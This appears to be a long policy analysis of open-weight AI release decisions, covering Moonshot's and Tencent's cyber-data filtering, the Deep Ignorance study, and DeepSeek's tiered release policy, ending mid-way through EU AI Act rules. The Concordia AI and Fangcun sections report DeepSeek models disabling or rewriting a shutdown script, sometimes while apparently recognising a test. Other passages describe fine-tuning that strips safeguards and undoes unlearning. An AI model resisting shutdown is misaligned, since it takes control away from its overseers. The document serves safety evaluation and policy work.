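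The company making the judgement usually gains from a release. Thinking Machines decided that Inkling's added risk was not material, and Z.ai decided that two weeks were enough. If a company hasn't stated its criterion, outsiders can disagree with its decision but cannot show that it broke its own rule. METR had the same problem when OpenAI described its threshold for gpt-oss as the outcome of a holistic process.

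Drug regulators use judgement to weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms, but they expect the company to state before a trial begins which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. A developer could likewise set the conditions for a single release in advance, without adopting a permanent threshold. On 14 August, for instance, Z.ai could have said that it would keep the weights back until software makers had fixed nine out of ten critical flaws on its register, or until a week of hostile fine-tuning could no longer bring GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models at building attacks. It could also have named an outside partner to publish the result. Either condition might have been badly chosen, but people outside the company could have checked whether Z.ai had met it before it released the weights.

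## Removing dangerous capabilities before release: Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Z.ai postponed the GLM-5.3 download but published the model with its hacking skills intact. In the autumn of 2026, two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and Tencent, tried to weaken those skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 before release by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. How well this works depends on when the developer removes the material and whether the model can infer the missing skills from the remaining data.

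### Refusing, unlearning and never learning

Suppose Alder wants to publish its biology model without helping anyone make a virus. The cheapest option is to train the finished model to refuse, but the knowledge stays in the weights, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

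Alder could instead try unlearning, which means changing the finished model's weights so that it does badly on one topic but as well as before on everything else. One common method trains the model to produce meaningless internal signals whenever the topic comes up, and uses ordinary texts to preserve its other abilities. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, but often only hides it, so a little further training can bring it back.

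With data filtering, Alder would remove the dangerous texts before training. Language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, and researchers have found it hard to remove afterwards. If the model never learned a subject, an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover and must teach the model from the beginning, which means finding and preparing the right texts and paying for the training. Filtering should therefore last longer than refusals or unlearning.

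The protection from filtering will not last forever, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems*. The practical aim is therefore to make that work burdensome. Mistakes in filtering are also hard to correct, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and then have to train the model again.

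### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They used the full collection for some models and a version without texts related to biological threats for others. Because they controlled the whole process, they could compare models that differed mainly in their training data.

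The filter first searched each document for terms that rarely appear outside dangerous areas of biology. Documents with too few of these terms went straight into the training data. A small language model then read the rest and judged whether to keep them. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, because the word search required little computation and cleared most of the documents. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

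The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without that knowledge, for example by picking the longest option. They found that filtering caused no loss on standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, though those tests could miss a loss that a working virologist would notice.

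The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on texts about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. This is strong compared with other safeguards, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on. The computing would be cheap for such a small model. Much of the protection comes from the difficulty of collecting that much relevant text, which would deter a lone amateur more than a government laboratory.

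Filtering failed when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information into the prompt, as a search tool would. The filtered models could use these passages because their general reasoning was intact. A further safeguard, trained in after pretraining, helped against this, but none of the combinations of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

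Given this finding, Alder would have to test its filtered model both with and without web access. A quiz without it would make the model look safe, but most people would connect the model to a search engine. With both results, Alder could measure how much of the protection comes from gaps in the model's knowledge and how much from an attacker's inability to find the missing information.

### Where filtering has worked

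In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic researchers removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's lead over random guessing on questions about these weapons fell by 33 percent, with no significant loss in useful skills. *Deep Ignorance* achieved a much larger reduction, though the two teams used different models, filters and tests.

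OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, which *Open Technical Problems* cites as an example of ineffective filtering. It is hard to tell why, because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much compute they used to filter it.

Across these studies, filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well on narrow scientific topics, perhaps because a model can reconstruct them from related material, and it does little about general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. How model size affects filtering is also unknown. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and larger models learn more from each example, so it could learn more from a few texts that slip through the filter.

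### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers who have already trained a model cannot filter its pretraining data without retraining it from scratch. Otherwise, they have to rely on unlearning or on training that makes the model tamper-resistant, meaning that its safeguards survive attempts to remove them by changing the weights.

Unlearning has done badly under attack. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reversed leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. This number is not directly comparable with the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, because steps can contain different amounts of text, but the gap is too large for step size alone to explain.

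In tamper-resistant training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported protection that lasted for hundreds of fine-tuning steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) examined this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack made the protection much weaker than its developers had reported.

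A developer can only prepare for the attacks it thinks of, while an attacker who has the weights can keep trying new ones in private. *Open Technical Problems* still describes tamper-resistance methods as worthwhile additions to filtering. For a release decision, a developer would need to report how much training the safeguard withstood, on what data and against how many different attacks, because outsiders can't check a claim of tamper resistance without those details.

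### What Moonshot removed

As Moonshot increased the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the improvement to two sources. The general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, contained security-related texts. The reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, included security tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but this is a little generous because someone had chosen to include the security tasks.

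Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs many web services. The model receives the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. A version trained with the security-related data included solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, while the release version solved 81.0 percent.

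Few developers publish a comparison of their filtered and unfiltered models, and this one shows that the filter had some effect. But the released model still solved about 90% as many tasks as the unfiltered one, and *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) notes that the released model outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3.

An attacker can also try more than three times. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match what the unfiltered version did in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the released model may never complete a few of them, no matter how many attempts it gets. For the others, the filter mostly increases the number of attempts needed.

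Part of the explanation may be that Moonshot began withholding training material on software flaws only after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited what K3 had learned about those flaws. K3 was already good at hacking. In the July test by the British and American institutes, it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the best American models, and NIST reports that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Because K3.1 Pro started with this knowledge, the 9.5-point drop may understate the effect of filtering the pretraining data so that a model never reads about the subject.

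Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its account, K3.1 Pro was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that the comparison rests on an internal test that outsiders cannot check.

Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, the last day of the period it had announced, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and a licence written for this model. Few people could fine-tune a model that large at home, so its size gives some protection against amateurs, but much less against anyone who can rent a data centre.

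### What Tencent removed

Tencent announced Hy4 on the same day, 4 November. The company had filtered material on exploit development, reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to see how it works) and penetration testing out of the training data, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Hy4 kept defensive skills, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. Tencent's press release also lists proof-of-concept work as a priority of the security training. A proof of concept is a small program that demonstrates a flaw, often by crashing the target, and it can be a first step towards a working attack.

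Tencent's security staff tested Hy4 and found no sign of an increased risk that people would use it to break into software or get around protections. They also concluded that it could not make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, gives these conclusions without scores. Even if they are correct, they don't show how much the filter contributed, since a model can also do badly at hacking because it is weak in general. To measure the filter's effect, Tencent would need to compare versions trained with and without the removed material, as Moonshot did.

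The company promised to publish the weights "in the coming days", along with system cards, which report how a developer tested a model. The weights came out on Friday 20 November, 16 days after the announcement, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

Tencent (2026) had already released an earlier version, Hy4 preview, with 770 billion weights, on 28 August. If the company trained the preview on the material it later removed, an attacker could start from that model instead. Moonshot has the same problem with Kimi K3. Removing a skill from a new release does not remove it from earlier ones, so it helps most when the new model would otherwise have been much more capable than its predecessors.

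### The British test of K3.1 Pro

On 8 December, five weeks after the weights came out, Britain's AI Security Institute published an independent test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated company networks. These have stronger defences than the earlier networks, including real-time antivirus software.

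Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack on a network called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 2 of 10. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version. Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy. With so few attempts, one extra success does not show that K3.1 Pro is the better hacker, but the model was the first open-weight one AISI had found at this level.

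K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to trick or modify it. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. At that price, the extra attempts that Moonshot's filter might require would hardly deter an attacker.

AISI did not compare the released model with the unfiltered version, so its results cannot show whether the filter made the model less dangerous. They show that K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking after the filtering. Moonshot might have helped a little by adding effective refusals, which would at least have stopped casual users who did not have a copy altered to remove them.

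Moonshot can fairly say that it kept to its principle, because Mythos 5 was about five months old when the K3.1 Pro weights appeared and Anthropic had more capable models by then. The problem is that the principle takes closed models as its baseline. In November, anyone could download a level of hacking skill that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations in June.

The limit also rises whenever the closed models improve, much as Alder's 3-point limit did with each new open release. A developer could avoid this by adding a fixed limit, such as requiring that a model be unable to break into certain defended networks.

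### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

*Deep Ignorance* concerned biological threats, and its success may not carry over to hacking. Dangerous biology depends on many particular facts, such as which strain to use or why a laboratory procedure tends to fail. Many of these facts appear in specialised literature that a filter can recognise by its vocabulary, and a model would have trouble deducing them from ordinary textbooks.

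Hacking depends more on skills that every good programmer needs. To repair a program that crashes, a developer works out how data moves through memory and which unexpected input caused the fault. An attacker reasons the same way and then works out how to exploit the fault. A model can still learn this reasoning when hacking manuals are filtered out of its training data, and filtering out everything that teaches it would leave the model unable to program. *Open Technical Problems* lists offensive and defensive security as an open question for this reason. It also raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes every filter.

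General improvements in how a model works can have the same effect. Companies are working to fix the weaknesses that kept gpt-oss out of simulated networks, such as giving up too soon. Hy4, for example, can operate command lines and graphical interfaces and carry out longer tasks than its preview version could. Tencent trained these abilities for office work and design, but an intruder in a company network needs them too.

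A model used for hacking can also look up information it lacks. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied to them at run time, and descriptions of software flaws are public because defenders need them. Moonshot's test partly reproduced this situation by giving the model the source code and a hint. Hacking also gives immediate feedback, so a model can correct a failed attack and try again within seconds, while someone growing a virus may wait days to learn that a step went wrong.

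Moonshot's results are consistent with this account but not conclusive, because the company filtered only the later stages of training. A fair test would repeat *Deep Ignorance* for hacking. It would train two models from scratch, one without any security material, give both the same programming training, and compare their hacking ability. If the gap is small, developers should not count on filtering to make a strong programming model safe to publish.

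### The cost to defenders

Defenders also routinely use the skills that Tencent removed. Penetration testers attack a client's network, with permission, to find its weak points. Analysts use reverse engineering to learn what malicious software does. Security teams with hundreds of reported flaws may build exploits to find out which flaws an intruder could actually use, and fix those first.

Tencent tried to draw the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. This suits a software company that wants to check its own code. It is less useful to a hospital that needs to know whether someone could get from a reception computer to the patient records, because the reliable way to find out is to attempt the intrusion.

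Moonshot argues that open weights improve security because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely receive attention. This argument also counts to some extent against Moonshot's filter, because a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at showing a busy administrator which flaws matter. Determined attackers can pay to restore the missing skills through fine-tuning, while a small security team probably cannot, so removing those skills more thoroughly could hurt defenders more than the best-funded attackers. It would still help against the much larger number of people who use a model without modifying it.

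K3.1 Pro's drop from 90.5 to 81.0 percent is too small to hinder defenders much or to give them much protection. A developer with a more effective filter would face a harder choice, but it could publish the filtered weights and keep the unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted defenders, as Thinking Machines proposes for the early steps of a staged release. Moonshot already has an unfiltered version, which it trained for the comparison. Defenders who can't send details of their systems to an outside service would have to use the weaker model.

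## DeepSeek's three tiers for open-weight release

DeepSeek tried to write a rule for all its future releases, whereas Moonshot and Tencent each had to justify a single one. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of a policy that sorts each new model into one of three tiers. It may publish the weights of a model in the highest tier only if it has recorded a safety margin, which is a gap between the model's estimated remaining risk and a level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The tier depends on how the model compares with models already available, so a model with the same score can fall into a different tier a few months later.

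### Four risks and two kinds of access

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, a 2026 article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), explains what DeepSeek looks for in each area. For chemical and biological risks, DeepSeek considers whether a model makes a weapon easier to design, obtain or use. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or people who make very important decisions. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) lists the behaviours that DeepSeek counts as loss of control, including self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes to the model's goals.

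In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that does deceive them. The absence of a tendency is less reassuring when the weights are open, because anyone who downloads the model can change its tendencies by fine-tuning it, which is usually easier than giving it a skill it lacks.

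DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the download separately, so it can sell access to a model without releasing the weights. Before it publishes weights, it repeats the tests with its service-level safeguards switched off, so the tested model is closer to what a downloader would receive. These tests are milder than OpenAI's worst-case testing of gpt-oss because the trained refusals stay in place.

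### What each tier requires

DeepSeek compares each candidate with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It does this in every risk area separately and ignores overall rankings. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the reason: a model that trails the best on average could still lead in one dangerous field. The tiers are:

- L1: the model is weaker than the strongest open model in that area. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its ordinary safety assessment.
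- L2: the model matches or exceeds the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which estimates how close the model comes to an unacceptable outcome, before it decides on release.
- L3: the model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the red-line analysis shows a safety margin and the company has recorded it internally.

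The technology journalist 程 (2026) lists three further conditions for L2 in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release. It must complete the test without service-level safeguards and consider a staged release. It must also get explicit approval from its AI ethics committee. Every candidate for open release has to take that test, so the main additions at L2 are the red-line analysis and the committee's approval. L3 models also need the committee's approval, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

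If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has three candidates that score 55, 66 and 82. The model that scores 55 is in L1, so DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary assessment. The model that scores 66 is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

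The model that scored 82 in hacking is in L3. It would be in L3 even if it scored far below every rival in biology, because reaching the closed frontier in any one area is enough. Suppose DeepSeek's experts believe a model would cross the red line for hacking at about 85. Because the policy doesn't set a minimum margin, they could record a margin of 3 points and publish the weights, or decide that 3 points is too little and keep the model on DeepSeek's own servers.

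### How one release changes the next tier

Now suppose DeepSeek publishes the model that scores 66. It becomes the strongest open model, so the reference rises from 60 to 66. A successor that scores 65 would have been in L2 a day earlier but is now in L1, where it needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval. A successor that scores 66 is still in L2, because that tier includes models that match the reference. It drops to L1 once another company publishes a model that scores 67.

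The upper limit moves in the same way. If a closed laboratory releases a model that scores 90, DeepSeek's unreleased model, which scores 82, drops from L3 to L2 and no longer needs a recorded margin. DeepSeek could therefore avoid that requirement by waiting for such a release, with no change to its model or the red line.

There is a reasonable case for moving references. If criminals can already download a model that scores 66, withholding one that scores 65 protects few people. Moving references also let DeepSeek keep the same rule as the technology changes, instead of choosing a new number every few months. The case is weaker when the later model is smaller or cheaper to run. Assessments of marginal risk usually have this problem, and it gets worse when models advance in small steps.

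Suppose the best closed model has reached 90 and the red line is still at 85. DeepSeek then publishes a series of models, starting with the one that scores 66.

| Release | Score | Strongest open model before release | Tier | Points below the red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 66 | 60 | L2 | 19 |
| Second | 72 | 66 | L2 | 13 |
| Third | 78 | 72 | L2 | 7 |
| Fourth | 84 | 78 | L2 | 1 |
| Fifth | 83 | 84 | L1 | 2 |

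None of the first four releases improves on the strongest open model by more than 6 points, but together they raise it by 24. Alder's rule only limited the lead over the best open model, so it would let such a series continue indefinitely. DeepSeek's red lines would end the series. A fifth model that gained another 6 points would reach 90, well past the line, and DeepSeek should then refuse to publish it. 程 adds that each risk estimate must record both the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. If DeepSeek does this carefully, the committee would see the total gain of 24 points as well as the latest 6.

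However, the fifth model gets no red-line analysis even though it is only 2 points below the line. This omission could matter more if the leading open model came from a company without such a policy. If a rival published a model that scored 88, past DeepSeek's red line, DeepSeek could place its own model that scored 86 in L1. Its ordinary assessment might still find the risk unacceptable, but placing the model in L1 would not prompt a comparison with the red line.

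Real red lines are also harder to apply than a score of 85. According to Guancha, DeepSeek takes five red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*. These describe harmful outcomes, which DeepSeek must assess by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used the same three-part analysis, which comes from the framework's first version, to examine seven kinds of risk.

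According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement for this analysis instead of fixed numerical limits. The experts could judge the margin comfortable at every step in the table, then, without noticing that it had shrunk from 19 points to 1. A fixed red line stops small steps from adding up only if people measure the distance to it the same way each time.

### Concordia AI's test of V4 Pro

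A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an outside assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the version of DeepSeek's main model released on 13 August. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment but agreed not to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) also states that the two sides fixed the fee in advance, regardless of the results.

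The full 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Of these, 16 measured what the model could do, 13 its behaviour and tendencies, and 7 how well its safeguards withstood attack. Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese open models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI also checked whether the model had seen benchmark questions before and searched the logs for signs that it had refused a task, cheated or recognised a test.

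The August model was much safer than the April one, and its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On some biology tests it scored above the human baselines. Under jailbreak attacks, in which testers keep adjusting their prompts until one works, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. DeepSeek's guardrails, which only the hosted service has, improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points.

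Concordia AI ran all its tests through an API, so it did not fine-tune the weights as a determined attacker could. FAR.AI, an American research group, had already found that V4 Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle across high-risk areas (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes the best-known result. The model worked on a task in an environment that contained a script for switching it off at the end. It disabled the script in 40 percent of the relevant runs without guardrails and 12 percent with DeepSeek's guardrails. In one run without guardrails, it rewrote the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

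The reliability of these percentages depends on the number of runs, which Faisal points out is missing from the public summary. If there were 25 runs in each condition, the model disabled the script in 10 of them without guardrails and 3 with them. The 95 percent confidence intervals would then be about 23 to 59 percent and 4 to 30 percent, which overlap. With 500 runs in each condition, the intervals would narrow to about 36 to 44 percent and 9 to 15 percent, and the benefit of the guardrails would be clear.

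The model also seemed to know it was being tested in 80 percent of the unguarded shutdown runs. If both percentages describe the same runs, it showed signs of this awareness in at least half of the runs in which it disabled the script. A model that detects a test might behave better, or it might treat the situation as a puzzle and act in ways it would not in real work. Concordia AI therefore urges caution in interpreting the result.

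Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from DeepSeek, found similar behaviour in a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in a separate test in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the instructions told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. Fangcun's researchers blamed a drive to finish the job that could override caution. The drop to 2 percent suggests that the model's behaviour depends heavily on how the user words the task. The two groups tested different models, so the similarity between the 39 and 40 percent rates may be a coincidence.

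### Which tier V4 Pro would have reached

DeepSeek released V4 Pro before it published the policy, so the tiers did not apply. Based on Concordia AI's findings, the model would now fall in L1 in every area because its dangerous capabilities were lower than the best open model's. It would not need red-line analysis or committee approval. But Concordia AI's main concern was the model's weak safeguards, and it warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk".

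Press accounts differ on what DeepSeek compares. Yicai Global describes the tiers in terms of capabilities and Guancha in terms of benchmark performance, while 程 writes that an L1 model's risk is below that of the strongest open model. Weak safeguards or a tendency to disable shutdown scripts could move a model up a tier if DeepSeek compares risk, but not if it compares only capability. In that case, the ordinary assessment would have to catch both problems.

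A model's tier can also depend on which tests are used. In April, CAISI placed the first version of V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on its overall set of benchmarks. it-daily's *New AI Model* reports that the August version got only middling scores on general benchmarks but detected software flaws better than every other model tested by the Belgian firm Aikido Security. It found significantly more flaws than the closed Claude Opus 5, although some of its reports were imprecise. Anyone who judged hacking ability by Aikido's test alone could have put V4 Pro in L3. Concordia AI's tests are a better basis for a decision because they covered a wider range of hacking skills, but a company that wants a lower tier could choose tests on which its model scores lower.

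The date of the comparison can also change the tier. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, Z.ai had not yet published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking than earlier open models. Concordia AI ran its assessment later, so it included GLM-5.3 in the comparison. V4 Pro trailed the best open model in that assessment, but it might not have been in L1 on the day of its release.

### Whether loss of control belongs in the standard

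DeepSeek made loss of control one of its four risk areas. Tse and colleagues left it out of the framework for open-weight models that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai because they saw too little evidence that open release makes it worse. They do not dismiss the risk itself, since Concordia AI's general framework includes it and Brian Tse also worked on the V4 Pro assessment.

Their position follows from the idea of marginal risk. A model that resists shutdown could resist it on its developer's servers as well as on a stranger's computer. V4 Pro showed only limited ability to copy or improve itself, and anyone who runs it at home can switch off the machine. Fangcun's result suggests that a plain instruction may prevent much of the behaviour, and anyone who downloads the model can write one. Open weights also help outside researchers study why a model resists.

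The V4 Pro assessment provides some evidence for DeepSeek's choice. The model disabled the script more often without guardrails, so people who run their own copy may see this behaviour more often than customers of the hosted service. However, disabling a script still falls far short of humans losing control of the model.

The argument for including the area becomes stronger as models improve. A closed model that tried to spread would first have to obtain its own weights, which its developer guards. Releasing the weights for anyone to download removes that obstacle.

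DeepSeek's approach is the more prudent one for a decision that nobody can reverse. Testing for loss of control costs little compared with training a model, and a developer that skips it may not learn that the evidence has changed. But if the tiers measure only capability, a weak model with a strong tendency to resist shutdown would still go into L1. For loss of control to affect a model's tier, DeepSeek would need a separate limit on tendencies.

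### Who would enforce the policy

DeepSeek's own staff decide whether a release meets the conditions. The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two deputies, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts if it considers this necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test score, but it protects the release decision less, because people from the teams that build and sell the model sit on the committee. 刘 doubts whether companies will strictly keep safety promises they wrote themselves when these conflict with their commercial interests.

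DeepSeek promises a model card with every release, including a statement that it has assessed the model under the policy, a summary of the results and its reasons for releasing the model. It does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 margin, so a reader could learn that DeepSeek found a margin but not how wide it was. 程 lists how to quantify the margin as one of the policy's unsolved problems.

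DeepSeek has a fair reason to keep some details private, since an attacker could learn from a full biological analysis which skills the model lacks and how to add them. It could still let an outside body read the analysis and publish a verdict. The V4 Pro assessment shows that the company is willing to pay for a critical report it cannot veto, but it commissioned that report voluntarily and received it more than three months after releasing the model. The internal record still has some value, because a regulator could demand to see it after an accident, and its date would make it harder for DeepSeek to invent a justification later.

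The policy also relies on licence and use terms that cover the harms it names. However, DeepSeek mostly publishes its weights under the MIT licence, and ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License* describes terms that allow unrestricted use. Such terms are hard to reconcile with the policy. If DeepSeek adds a ban on cyberattacks to the MIT licence, the result is no longer the MIT licence. If it puts the ban in separate terms of use, someone who obtained the weights under MIT can reply that they already have permission. Even a clear ban would be as hard to enforce as the bans in Meta's Llama licence.

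The policy's status is uncertain. DeepSeek posted the summary in the transparency section of its website on the evening of 3 December. On 4 December Guancha reported that the summary had disappeared and published screenshots of the page from both days. Guancha based its account of the contents on a copy saved by social media users and reported no explanation for the removal. Two days later, ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current and did not mention the removal.

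DeepSeek may have taken the summary down to correct it, or because it reconsidered the policy. The internal rules could remain in force either way, because the document only summarised them. But if DeepSeek publishes an L3 model next year without a margin, critics will have to quote a saved copy of a rule that the company may say it has withdrawn.

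## The European Union's conditional exemption for open models

DeepSeek's release policy is voluntary, but the EU AI Act is binding and has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Act doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing weights, but it does impose legal duties on them. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls a systemic risk. In that case, they must meet all of these duties and heavier ones as well.

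The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Uploading the weights to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. The developer, not the hosting site, is then the "provider" and must meet the obligations.

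### Duties that an open release removes

Article 53 of the Act gives every provider four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to companies that want to build the model into their own products, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

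A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, as the European Commission's *Article 53* page shows. The Commission keeps these requirements because published weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

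The Act's drafters reasoned that open models help research and business, and that a developer who publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use is already fairly transparent. This is a sensible reason to waive transparency paperwork, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a model is. If Alder trained its biology model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and published it under the MIT licence, it would need a copyright policy and a training summary. Unless the Commission intervened, it would not have to test whether the model helps anyone make a virus.

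### What counts as open

The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence: research-only use, a ban on redistribution, a requirement for an extra licence above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. Llama's 700-million-user clause disqualifies its licence. The Muse Model License most likely fails too, because it requires a separate agreement from larger hosting companies.

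It is less clear which safety restrictions a licence can include. The Commission says that a licence should restrict use only by requiring attribution and sharing under comparable terms. But it also accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on building biological weapons would presumably be allowed. The security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is less certain to qualify, because although it sounds like a safety term, it is triggered by a company's revenue and not by the risk of what the company does.

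A developer may verify users before they download a model if the checks are reasonable and do not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. But the model must be available to anyone interested, so releasing weights only to selected laboratories would not qualify for the exemption. Charging for access ends the exemption, but offering optional paid support does not. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as payment unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security.

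In a staged release, a developer may first offer a model only as a hosted service. Because the weights are not yet public, these rules require the developer to give full documentation to European customers and authorities. That requirement ends when the developer publishes the weights, even though it can no longer control them after that.

The Commission defines "open" more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does, since it allows some limits on use and does not require developers to release the training code or detailed information about the training data.

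### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these capabilities are difficult to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

A developer can estimate the number with a short formula:

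operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

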